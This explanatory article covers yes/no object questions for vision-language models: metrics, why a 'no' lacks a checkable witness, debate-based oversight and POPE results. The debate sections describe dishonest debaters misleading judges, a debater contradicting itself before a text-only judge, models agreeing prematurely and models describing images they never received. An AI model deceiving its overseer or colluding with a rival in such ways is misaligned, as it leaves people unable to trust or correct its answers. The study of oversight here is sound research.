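# Absent-object questions and missed objects in vision-language models

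## What "is there an X?" asks, and the four possible outcomes

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. One of the simplest questions is whether an object is present, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" A model can wrongly answer "yes" when there is no dog, which is the yes/no form of what researchers call object hallucination, or wrongly answer "no" when there is one, which is the yes/no form of object omission.

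A "yes" can also be easier to check than a "no". With a "yes", many models can supply a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the dog is, and a person can look inside it, but a "no" comes with no such box. This matters most to an overseer, meaning a person or another model that must accept or reject the answer without seeing the full image. The central question is what such an overseer learns from a "no".

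### From an image to one word

Most VLMs have a vision encoder, which converts an image into lists of numbers, a small connecting network, and a language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. The model then averages neighbouring patches until a grid of 16 × 16 remains, and a linear projection converts the resulting 256 visual tokens to the width that the language model works with. Each visual token therefore stands for a square about 56 pixels wide. A key that is 20 pixels long shares its token with whatever lies around it. (The correspondence is rough, since the encoder also passes information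 between patches.)

The language model receives these visual tokens along with the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says of Qwen 2.5 VL, another open family, that the visual tokens enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The model then generates its answer as ordinary text. "Yes" is a single token, as Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein note in *DASH* (2025), so a model told to reply in one word computes a probability for "yes" and a probability for "no" and, in the simplest setting, outputs the likelier word. This procedure does not include a region-by-region search of the picture that ends with an empty result. A model that writes out its reasoning first, or that can crop and enlarge parts of the image, may come closer to a search, but its final "no" is still a token that had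 a higher probability than "yes".

A bounding box is four numbers, usually the coordinates of two opposite corners. The Qwen3-VL models scale coordinates to a range from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In a photograph 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high, a box from (250, 500) to (500, 750) would span pixels 400 to 800 across and 600 to 900 down. A VLM writes these numbers as text tokens, whereas a classical object detector has a component trained specifically for localisation. *An Architecture-Led Hybrid Report on Body Language Detection Project* (2025) calls the VLM's approach fragile for this reason. A VLM's box can therefore be in the wrong place or around the wrong thing, but an overseer who receives the contents of the box may notice the error.

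### Four outcomes

The object is either present or absent, and the model answers "yes" or "no", so there are four possible outcomes. The abbreviations are the standard ones in statistics, with "yes" as the positive answer.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **X is present** | correct yes (true positive, TP) | miss (false negative, FN) |
| **X is absent** | false yes (false positive, FP) | correct no (true negative, TN) |

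Questions in the bottom row are absent-object questions. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on images of familiar objects that lack an expected part, such as an aircraft without its horizontal stabilizer. The models tended to report the missing part as present. In one case, a model used a cropping tool correctly and obtained a crop in which the stabilizer was plainly missing, but then said that the crop had cut it off.

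The dataset's annotators usually decide which row a question belongs in. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, count an object as present if the annotators of COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with 80 object categories, marked that category in the image. This works for most photographs, but it is less clear-cut for a photograph of a cake with a picture of a dog on it. Hsu and colleagues treat the dog as a depiction and count no dog as present, so answering "yes" to "is there a dog in the image?" is an error, even though a model that does so has not obviously misunderstood anything. Some of the errors recorded in a table come from cases like this one.

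### The rates, and one example by hand

Suppose a model answers 100 questions (the numbers are invented). The object is present in 40 of the images and absent from 60. When it is present, the model answers "yes" 28 times (true positives, TP) and "no" 12 times (false negatives, FN). When it is absent, the model answers "no" 57 times (true negatives, TN) and "yes" 3 times (false positives, FP).

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
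|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 12/40 = 30% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 28/40 = 70% |
| True negative rate | TN / (TN + FP) | 57/60 = 95% |
| False-yes rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 3/60 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 28/31 = 90.3% |
| Reliability of a "no" | TN / (TN + FN) | 57/69 = 82.6% |
| Share of "yes" answers | (TP + FP) / all | 31/100 = 31% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 85/100 = 85% |
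| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 56/71 = 78.9% |

The miss rate and the true negative rate each use a single row of the two-by-two table. They measure how the model answers when the object is present and when it is absent, respectively. An overseer knows the model's answer but not the truth, and so needs a rate calculated down a column. For a "no", that rate is the reliability of a "no", which statisticians call the negative predictive value. In the example, 12 of the model's 69 "no" answers are wrong, about one in six. Neither the 30% miss rate nor the 95% true negative rate gives that figure by itself, because it also depends on the base rate, which is how often the object is present among the images asked about (here 40%). Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

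It is easy to confuse the true negative rate with the reliability of a "no", even when explaining the difference. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* (Hicks, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), a guide for clinicians, gives the same formulas as above, but its text defines both rates as correctly classified negatives divided by all samples "classified as negative". That definition is correct only for the reliability of a "no". When comparing published numbers, it is safer to check the denominators than to rely on the names.

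### Why F1 says so little about a "no"

Many papers summarise a model's yes/no answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. By the definition of a harmonic mean,

2/F1 = 1/precision + 1/recall = (TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP = (2TP + FP + FN)/TP,

and turning this over gives F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TN has dropped out. To see what that does, keep 28 correct "yes" answers, 12 misses and 3 false "yes" answers from the example, but cut the correct "no" answers from 57 to 3. F1 stays at 78.9%. The true negative rate falls from 95% to 50%, and the reliability of a "no" from 82.6% to 20%.

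That comparison changes the set of questions, which makes F1 look slightly worse than it is. If the questions stay the same, every correct "no" that a model loses becomes a false "yes", which F1 does penalize, but only mildly. Suppose a balanced set has n questions about present objects and n about absent ones. A model that always answers "yes" has TP = n, FP = n and FN = 0, so its F1 is 2n/3n, or 66.7%, even though its true negative rate is zero. A coin toss has the same expected accuracy as this model, 50%, and on average gets half of the absent objects right, but its expected counts give an F1 of only 50%. A model that always answers "no" also has an accuracy of 50%, and its F1 is 0.

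Such a model has existed. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE, a test that polls models about equal numbers of present and absent objects, and on two of its three sets of questions about COCO images a model called MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" every time. Its accuracy was 50%, its recall 100% and its F1 66.67%. On the hardest set another model, MiniGPT-4, beat it by 16.6 points of accuracy but by only 4.7 points of F1, and F1 was the paper's main metric. Li and colleagues also printed the share of "yes" answers, which exposes the problem at once. (A warning for anyone who reads the paper: its text describes recall as the share of correct answers to questions whose answer is "no". A model that never answered "no" could not have scored 100% on that, so the numbers evidently follow the usual definition.)

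Hicks and colleagues point out that F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If "no" is the positive answer, F1 becomes 2TN / (2TN + FN + FP), and the always-yes model scores 0. Another remedy is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells and runs from −1 to +1. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* argues for it because a model scores high only if it gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right. The invented example scores 0.69. Neither score is the probability that a given "no" is correct.

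### A "no" and three things that resemble it

A description of an image leaves most things out. The caption "a man on a bench" doesn't show that the model would answer "no" if asked whether there is a bicycle. An explicit "no" is a claim that can be false, whereas a model that doesn't mention an object may never have produced an answer about it. Some definitions don't separate the two cases. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) uses "omission" for any failure "to identify or describe" an object that is present, which covers both a wrong "no" and a short caption that leaves the object out.

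There is some evidence that models' captions leave out objects the models deny when asked. Li and colleagues took the objects to which two models had answered "no" and looked for them in the same models' captions. InstructBLIP's captions named none of the 1,303 objects it had denied, and MiniGPT-4's named 5 of 1,445. Li and colleagues read this as a sign that the yes/no answers reflect what the models perceive. It does show that the captions seldom contradicted the answers, but InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words elsewhere in the paper, and captions that short name few objects of any kind. An overseer would like to infer that an object is absent when the caption omits it, but InstructBLIP is a counterexample. It answered "yes" to around 94% of direct questions about present objects, including many that would not have fit in an eight-word caption.

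Captions do occasionally deny that an object is present, as in "no cars are visible". Hsu and colleagues collected such denials from the captions of five models. If the mix of phrasings in their benchmark holds for ordinary captions, denials make up less than 1% of object mentions for each model. CHAIR, a common metric that compares the objects a caption names with those in the image, counted between 30% and 68% of the collected denials as hallucinations, depending on the model, because it registers a word like "cars" but ignores the "no" before it. A correct denial can therefore count against a model on CHAIR and in its favor on another test.

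The two-by-two table doesn't cover questions asked without an image. If an upload fails and the model receives only the words "is there a fracture in this X-ray?", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. Models often answer anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without supplying any, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans, most answers were diseases, but "normal" was among the most frequent single answers. The "normal" answers are the troubling ones for an overseer, because each amounts to a "no" for every disease and looks the same as a "normal" based on a real scan.

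*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that training data never contain absent or mismatched images, so training never settles what the model should do without a matching image, and the model fills in a likely one from the question. Absent objects are common in training data, since any photograph lacks most objects, but questions about them may be scarce. The paper also observes that people ask questions because something is visible, which would tend to bias a model towards "yes" even when it has the image.

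Finally, an absent-object question differs from a negated question. "Is there a dog in the image?" contains no negation; only the correct answer is negative. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested negation in the question itself by turning items like "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?", with two answers to choose from. The accuracy of the best of the 20 models tested, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% on the original questions to 72.7% on the negated ones. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) likewise tests whether models can match images with descriptions that include some objects and exclude others. These models are old by now, but the distinction still matters because a model could handle the word "not" perfectly and still overlook a small dog, or detect every dog and misinterpret a negated question. "Is there no dog in the image?" tests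 both abilities at once, and a bare "no" in reply is ambiguous even between people.

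## The logical argument: why a "no" has no bounding box to check

"There is a pedestrian in the image" is a claim about at least one region of the image. "There is no pedestrian in the image" is a claim about every region. Let R be the set of all regions, meaning rectangles of any size and position, and let X(r) mean that region r shows an X. Then:

- presence: ∃r ∈ R, X(r) ("some region shows X")
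- absence: ∀r ∈ R, ¬X(r) ("no region shows X")

Each formula is the negation of the other, so exactly one of them is true of any image. *VALSE* (2021), a benchmark for vision-language models, tests this contrast with captions such as "There are animals shown" and "There are no animals shown". The captions differ by one word, but verifying them requires very different evidence.

### One region or every region

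Suppose a model answers "yes" and returns a box. If the box shows a pedestrian, the presence claim is true, whatever the rest of the image contains. The box is then a witness, a single item that is enough to establish a claim of existence. The term comes from complexity theory, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, apply it to the supervision of AI systems. They write such claims as ∃x. H(q, x), where q is the question, x is the witness and H is a check that the judge can carry out. The judge can check x even though finding it may be too hard, just as someone who would never have spotted the pedestrian in a crowded street scene can still recognise her in a crop.

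If the model answers "no", the overseer can ask for crops of one region after another and find no pedestrian in any of them. Each crop settles ¬X(r) only for the region it shows, and the claim still depends on all the others. Two photographs could be identical inside every crop while only one has a pedestrian, somewhere outside the crops. The overseer would receive the same evidence from both, so any rule based on the crops alone would give the same verdict on both "no" answers and be wrong about one of them.

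An image of 896 × 896 pixels contains about 161 billion rectangles with corners on the pixel grid, but they overlap so heavily that nobody needs to check them all. A search of a 1,600 × 1,200 photograph might use square windows 200, 400 and 800 pixels wide, each shifted by half its width, plus the whole image, for a total of 165 + 35 + 6 + 1 = 207 views. Because neighboring windows overlap by half, an object up to half as wide and half as tall as a window fits entirely inside at least one window of that size. Without the overlap, a boundary between windows could cut a pedestrian in two. The search needs several window sizes because a bus can be too large for a 200-pixel window, and a distant pedestrian may disappear when software shrinks the whole photograph to fit the model's input.

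The checker must also judge the views correctly. If it reports a pedestrian in 1% of the views that have none, and these errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about seven of every eight images without a pedestrian. The errors wouldn't be quite independent, since the windows overlap. A stricter threshold removes some of the alarms but causes more misses. An overseer can review the alarms and dismiss the false ones, but a miss produces no alarm to review.

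A VLM that answers "no" in one token provides no list of views. *VIRO* (2026), a system that locates objects from descriptions, formally defines its output as a box if the target exists and the empty set ∅ otherwise, and ∅ contains no region to crop.

### Soundness, completeness and three boxed cars

Logicians call a proof system sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. For a model that reports objects to an overseer, soundness means that the claims the overseer accepts are true, and completeness means that the model reports every object present. A model that never reports anything is sound, because it makes no claims of presence that could be false. Putting a box labelled "pedestrian" around every patch of the image would make a model complete for pedestrians, but the boxes would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish patches that contain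 pedestrians from patches that don't.

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of objects present that the model reports. If each "yes" comes with a box, the overseer can estimate precision by inspecting the boxes. The boxes alone are not enough to estimate recall, because recall also depends on how many objects the model missed, and missed objects have no boxes.

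For example, an overseer might receive three crops from a 1,600 × 1,200 street photograph. The model has labelled each one "car" and added the sentence "There is no pedestrian." Two of the crops measure 400 × 300 pixels and the third 300 × 200. Together they cover, without overlapping, 300,000 of 1,920,000 pixels, or about 16% of the photograph. A distant pedestrian 15 pixels wide and 40 high would occupy 0.03% of the photograph.

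| Claim | Can the overseer test it with the three crops? |
|---|---|
| Each box contains a car | Yes, by looking |
| There are at least three cars | Yes, if the crops show three different cars |
| There are exactly three cars | No, a fourth could be outside the boxes |
| There is no pedestrian inside the boxes | Yes, as far as the resolution allows |
| There is no pedestrian in the photograph | No, 84% of it is out of sight |

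An exact count is partly a negative claim, like a "no" answer. Three bounding boxes can show that an image contains at least three cars, but "exactly three" also means that no other region shows a car.

Boxes around other objects can make a "no" look better supported than it is. *TWIST & SCOUT* (2024) describes a method for teaching models to locate objects. Its prompt for generating negative training examples includes the answer that there is a red minivan, "not an aeroplane", along with the minivan's coordinates. A reader can use the coordinates to confirm the minivan, but not to rule out an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture, unless the minivan fills it.

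Three accurate boxes may support the "no" indirectly, because a model that is good at finding cars is probably good at finding pedestrians. This inference from the model's competence needs data on how precision and recall are related in that model, since one can easily rise while the other falls. If the developers make a model more cautious, so that it reports an object only when the evidence is overwhelming, its boxes become more accurate but it misses more objects. The overseer in the example would then be more impressed by the crops, even though accepting the "no" would be less safe.

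### A crop still needs a judge

A "yes" with a box can be checked, but the box doesn't prove that the object is there. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (2026), researchers asked a model for the location of parts that were not in a sketch, such as the bell of an airplane. The model placed the bell "at the top of the wing". It never stated that a part was absent, and its answers about absent parts read just like its answers about real ones. The researchers' method for extracting a location from the model also returned one for absent parts, which they describe as a method that "localises without verifying existence". An overseer can still catch the error by looking at the top of the wing and finding no bell.

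Whoever checks the crop can misread it. A crop may be too blurred to tell a pedestrian from a signpost, or too tight to show that the pedestrian is on a billboard. The model in *MissingBench-Verified* that obtained the right crop of the aircraft and then misread it would have been a poor judge of its own evidence. The crop also has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues make this a condition of their scheme: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". In practice, the overseer's own software should cut the crop from the original file, using only the coordinates from the model.

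If the overseer rejects the box, they have learned only that this region doesn't show a pedestrian. The "yes" might still be true because there could be a pedestrian elsewhere in the image. So a bad box is a reason to withdraw the claim that a pedestrian is present, but recording "no pedestrian" would be the same unsupported step as before.

### Absences with a known place

Some absences do have a box. *Absence is Presence* (2026) describes how systems that monitor safety gear on building sites treat workers with helmets and workers without helmets as separate categories of object. A detector can draw a box around a bareheaded worker, and anyone can check it, because a worn helmet would be on the worker's head. Checking "no helmet on this head" therefore requires looking at only one region, rather than every region, as "no helmet anywhere on the site" would. Large objects are also easier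 to rule out. A small thumbnail of the whole photograph is enough to rule out an elephant that would fill half the frame, but a crop can't rule out a distant pedestrian.

Even when we know where to look for an absence, the evidence has to come from that place. *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about a walk through a simulated house. Some questions ask whether an object had gone out of view by the end of the route. The software that generated the questions also stored frames as evidence for each answer, but for these questions it could store only the first and last frames in which the object was visible. In one example, a bed is in view in frames 0 and 1 and out of view from frame 2 onwards, so the stored evidence is frames 0 and 1. The answer "it disappeared" is correct, but both frames show the bed. Adding a later frame would supply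 the missing evidence, since the question is about what the camera shows at the end.

With the stored frames, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 40.2% of the 102 questions of this type correctly. It's hard to know how much the bad evidence contributed to that score. The same model scored 49.0% when it received only the answer options, without the question or images, so the options themselves contained clues to the answers.

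### One box overturns a false "no"

The asymmetry also helps the overseer, because a single genuine crop of the pedestrian refutes a false "no", however many empty crops came before. By contrast, no crop of empty pavement refutes a "yes" given without a box. This suggests that the overseer doesn't have to examine every region if a rival model, with the full image and an incentive to find a pedestrian, has searched and produced no such crop.

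Irving and colleagues proposed a general form of this arrangement, called debate. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making statements, and a weaker or less informed judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. With two statements, the formula becomes ∃x∀y. H(q, x, y), meaning the first debater wins if some statement x survives every possible reply y. A claim of absence fits this form if x is "no pedestrian" and y is any box the rival can offer. The overseer then checks one box instead of every region. The proposal rests on the claim, which its inventors call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

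Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole digit. One argued for the true label and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels. When the judge received six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose three pixels each, and the dishonest one had to commit to a single false label in advance, the judge picked the honest debater's label 88.9% of the time. With four pixels in total, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

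The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The debaters were allowed to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, never the black background. Irving and colleagues suspect that this rule was the cause, because an honest debater could otherwise have refuted an "8" by revealing a black pixel where an 8 needs a stroke. Under the rule, the debaters could not show that a stroke was missing, even at a known location.

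Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel and Bob knows it, he can reveal that pixel and win, so "not spending it is an admission that Alice is telling the truth". By the same reasoning, if the rival doesn't produce a box around a pedestrian, that counts as an admission that there isn't one. But the inference works for the pixel only because Bob can see it and wants to win. He also doesn't have to search for it, because Alice has told him where it is.

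Later work on debate has mostly used text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews experiments in which the judge can't read a long story but can see short verified quotes from it, which serve the same purpose as a genuine crop of an image. When the judge had access to the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. An overseer without the image has less information than the debaters, which is the more favourable case for debate.

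### A debate before a judge without the image

The closest experiment on images is in Adhikari and Lapata's *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025). They used four open VLMs of about 7 billion parameters each and three sets of questions: MME (yes/no questions about pictures), MMMU (college-level problems) and MathVista (mathematical problems). For each pair of models, they selected the questions on which the two disagreed. Each model then defended its own answer for two rounds, and a text-only language model with 32 billion parameters judged the debate.

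The judge received the question, the two answers, the debate transcript and each debater's written description of the image, but not the image itself or a crop of it. Adhikari and Lapata note that this differs from the text debates, where debaters could show the judge passages of the story. The two Molmo models can point to locations in an image, but this judge receives a location only as text. For comparison, Adhikari and Lapata also ran "consultancy", in which a single model argues for its answer and the judge asks it questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the disputed questions, pooled over the three collections.

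| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Debate beat the models' own answers in every row, but for the strongest model the gain was only 5.5 points, and consultancy did nearly as well. Debate's accuracy is also modest. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so a judge who tosses a coin gets 50% of those questions right. For some pairs of very unequal models, such as Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MME, debate made the answers worse.

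In one printed debate about a map of hospital beds, a debater states in the first round that Georgia has a darker shade than New Jersey, and in the second that New Jersey is distinctly darker than Georgia. The judge had only the transcript, so it could notice the contradiction but couldn't tell which statement was true. A crop of the two states could have settled the matter. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can lead the judge to a false conclusion, and they suggest partial visual access as future work. Their experiment shows that written arguments about an image have some value to a judge who can't see it, but it doesn't test the more promising idea of a rival that overturns a false "no" with a bounding box.

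Such a test wouldn't be hard to build. *AIM* (2026), a debate system for multimodal models, already records the coordinates of proposed crops and a confidence that each one contains decisive evidence, although no crop could be decisive for a "no" about the whole image.

### What a rival's silence proves

Adhikari and Lapata's procedure discards every question on which the two models agree, so if both miss a pedestrian and answer "no", there is no debate and the judge never considers the question. Letting the judge see the image doesn't necessarily solve this. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) instructs its judge to read the image but to choose only among the answers that appeared in the debate. If every debater said "no", a judge who follows these instructions can't answer "yes", even after spotting the pedestrian.

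The value of the agreement depends on whether the models miss the same objects. In the invented example from the first section, 57 of the 69 "no" answers were correct and 12 were misses, a reliability of 82.6%. Suppose a rival model searches those 69 images, and the overseer inspects its boxes and correctly rejects the false ones. If the rival finds 70% of the missed objects, the same rate at which the first model found objects in general, it recovers 8.4 of the 12 on average. The reliability of the remaining "no" answers then rises to 57/60.6, or 94.1%. If the rival tends to miss the same objects as the first model and finds only one of the 12, reliability rises only to 57/68, or 83.8%. The two cases look alike to the overseer, because in both the rival finds nothing in most of the images.

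Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard every pair of models did so more often than chance, and on another 97.5% of pairs did. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, which means that adding a better second model may not fix the problem. These rates don't carry over directly to yes/no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. Here we need to know how often the second model misses an object that the first one missed. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows cases in which three independently trained VLMs give the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the picture. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that models can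 share a blind spot, but not how often they do.

A rival may also submit no region because it agreed too readily with the first model. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) reports that some open models of the time were so easily misled by other debaters that they agreed prematurely, so the researchers used only Gemini-Pro-Vision and GPT-4o. Today's models are much stronger, but it is still sensible to have the rival search before it receives the first model's answer. An overseer could also require the rival to argue "yes" regardless of its own answer, so that it always submits its best candidate for a pedestrian. Even a poor candidate is somewhat more informative than none, though a rival that can't detect the pedestrian still won't submit the right region.

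### When missing evidence licenses a "no"

People can draw sound negative conclusions from missing evidence. If a name isn't on a flight's final manifest, we can conclude that the person wasn't booked on the flight, but we can conclude almost nothing from a name missing from the first twenty results of a search. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *When Absence Is Evidence*. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence covers. When the evidence doesn't mention the thing in question, "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning the question's scope lies inside the evidence's. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

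They tested whether language models apply this rule, using only text. The core of their benchmark is 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair share a question and a list of facts, and differ only in how the source is described. One pair asks whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and lists three titles without that phrase. The answer is "no" if the titles come from "the master index" of the proceedings, and "unknown" if they come from "the highlights digest". Half of the pairs vary completeness in this way. In the other half, one source is complete but covers too narrow a scope, such as only the main track when the question is about all tracks.

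Min and colleagues count two kinds of error. Over-closure is a "no" where the evidence supports only "unknown", and under-closure is an "unknown" where "no" was justified. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, first with a plain prompt and then with several others, including one that states the rule and asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both members of a pair correct |
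|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, plain | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 24.8 | 4.9 | 70.9 |

With the plain prompt, all three models gave an unjustified "no" (over-closure) more often than a needlessly cautious "unknown" (under-closure). The rule and the reasoning helped overall, but much less where the source only hinted that it was partial, as "highlights digest" does. On those examples, the models correctly answered "unknown" 16.0%, 22.1% and 6.7% of the time, in the order of the table. Qwen's rate was down from 24.7% with the plain prompt. A different prompt that told the models to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut Qwen's over-closure to 13.0% but raised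 its under-closure to 30.6%.

The pattern also appeared in a smaller set of real documents, built from conference proceedings and drug labels. With the plain prompt, Gemma answered "no" for 97% of the complete title lists and about 99% of the partial ones, so its answers barely depended on whether the list was complete. The models tested were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may well do better.

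To apply the rule to images, we first have to define S(q) carefully. For "Is there a pedestrian in the image?", S(q) covers every visible region, at every scale at which a pedestrian could be recognised. It doesn't cover the pavement hidden behind a parked van, although a driver may want to know about that too. A model that reports "no pedestrian" after examining only the crossing has searched only part of S(q), as in the main-track index example. Three boxed cars are more like the highlights digest, since nothing indicates that the model listed everything it could have.

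A written description has the same weakness, even when the "no" is right. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) shows six questions about absent things, such as birds in a picture that has only sky behind a perforated sheet. Several competing models reported the birds or other absent objects, often with a count, while the paper's own model described what was there and concluded the object was absent. The paper selected these six because its model got them right and the others didn't. The description helps an overseer, who learns about the perforated sheet and can ask for a crop of it. But "the description mentions no birds" implies "there are no birds" only if the description would have mentioned any bird present, and an overseer who has only the text can't verify that.

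The 207-window search from earlier in this section comes closer to a complete record. If the overseer's own software cuts the windows and logs an answer for each, the overseer knows that the windows cover the photograph at the chosen scales. But the answers can still be wrong. Only completeness was in doubt with the title lists, because checking whether a phrase occurs is trivial, whereas a checker can receive exactly the right window of a photograph and still miss the pedestrian. Human annotators and separate detectors also miss objects, so adding either one to confirm the absence replaces a single error rate with a combination of several.

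## Polls with equal numbers of present and absent objects

An overseer who can't check a particular "no" can still learn how often the model's "no" answers have been wrong if someone questions the model about many images whose contents are known. The standard test of this kind is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues built from COCO's annotated photographs.

### Six questions about each image

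Li and colleagues took 500 random images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three objects marked by annotators. They asked six questions about each image, all in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three were about objects the annotators had marked, and three were about categories they hadn't. A full set therefore has 3,000 questions, and "yes" is the correct answer to half of them.

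Most of COCO's 80 categories are absent from any given photograph, and many are easy to rule out. Nobody expects a giraffe in an office. Li and colleagues therefore chose the absent objects in three ways, which gave them three sets of questions:

- **Random:** three categories drawn at random from those absent from the image.
- **Popular:** the three categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset but absent from this image.
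- **Adversarial:** the three absent categories that most often occur together with the objects that are in the image.

For an empty office with a laptop and a keyboard, the random set might include a question about a giraffe, the popular set one about a person, and the adversarial set one about a computer mouse. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that all three sets use the same questions about present objects. The 9,000 questions therefore include 4,500 tests of whether a model reports absent objects, but only 1,500 different tests of whether it misses present ones.

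Many researchers use a larger version. *Mask What Matters* (2026) describes it as 27,000 questions, with the same three sets for COCO and for two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. Li and colleagues had shown how to extend the method to images without annotations by using SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, to identify the objects present. When they tried this on COCO, InstructBLIP's accuracy on the adversarial set was 62.53% with SEEM's labels and 74.37% with human labels. They attribute such gaps to SEEM's finer segmentation, which makes the questions harder. But SEEM may also have missed some objects, and a correct "yes" about one of them would have been marked wrong.

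### What the models of 2023 answered

Li and colleagues reported accuracy and recall. Since half of the questions concern present objects, accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, so the true negative rate is twice the accuracy minus the recall. For InstructBLIP on the random set, this gives 2 × 88.73 − 93.93, or 83.5%. The table shows the true negative rates calculated this way for three of the five models.

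| Model | Recall (random set) | True negative rate, random | True negative rate, popular | True negative rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 99.8% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 82.7% | 73.0% | 54.2% | 49.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.9% | 83.5% | 68.8% | 55.4% |

LLaVA answered "yes" to 95.37% of the questions in the random set. It missed 3 of the 1,500 present objects and said that 1,364 of the 1,500 absent ones were present, so an overseer would have learned almost nothing from a "yes". It rarely answered "no", but 136 of its 139 "no" answers were correct.

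InstructBLIP was the best of the five models, but its accuracy fell from 88.73% on the random set to 74.37% on the adversarial set. Its recall stayed between 93% and 94%, so the drop came entirely from wrong answers about absent objects. On the adversarial set, it answered "yes" to almost half of the questions about absent objects.

These results are now out of date. In *SpecLook*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report that Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with only two billion parameters, reaches accuracies of 92.1%, 89.1% and 87.6% on the random, popular and adversarial sets. They also tested DeepEyes-7B, which can crop and enlarge parts of an image before it answers. With this tool, its accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.1% on the random set but fell from 87.3% to 81.8% on the adversarial set. Ding and Zhang observe that a model misses small objects when it views the whole image, but tends to report absent ones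 when it zooms in. This makes it risky for an overseer to confirm a "no" by having the model look at one enlarged region after another.

Li and colleagues also argued that POPE gives stable results. They asked LLaVA the question in four wordings, and its F1 ranged only from 66.67% to 68.65%. But LLaVA was a poor choice for this test because it answered "yes" so often that its F1 could hardly differ from the 66.67% that a model gets by always answering "yes".

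### Frequent objects and frequent companions

The popular and adversarial sets were harder, as Li and colleagues had predicted from the training data. Developers had built most of the instructions for these models (examples of requests with good answers) from COCO images, in which a few categories account for a large part of all objects. Li and colleagues hypothesized that the models learned to mention frequent objects and objects that often appear with whatever is visible.

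They tested this on captions. For each image, they listed the objects that a model's caption mentioned but the annotations did not contain, and calculated the share that belonged to the ten most frequent categories in COCO. For example, an image scores 0.5 if two of four such objects are in the top ten. The average over all images was between 0.42 and 0.55 for the four models. If these objects were spread evenly across the 80 categories, it would be about 0.125.

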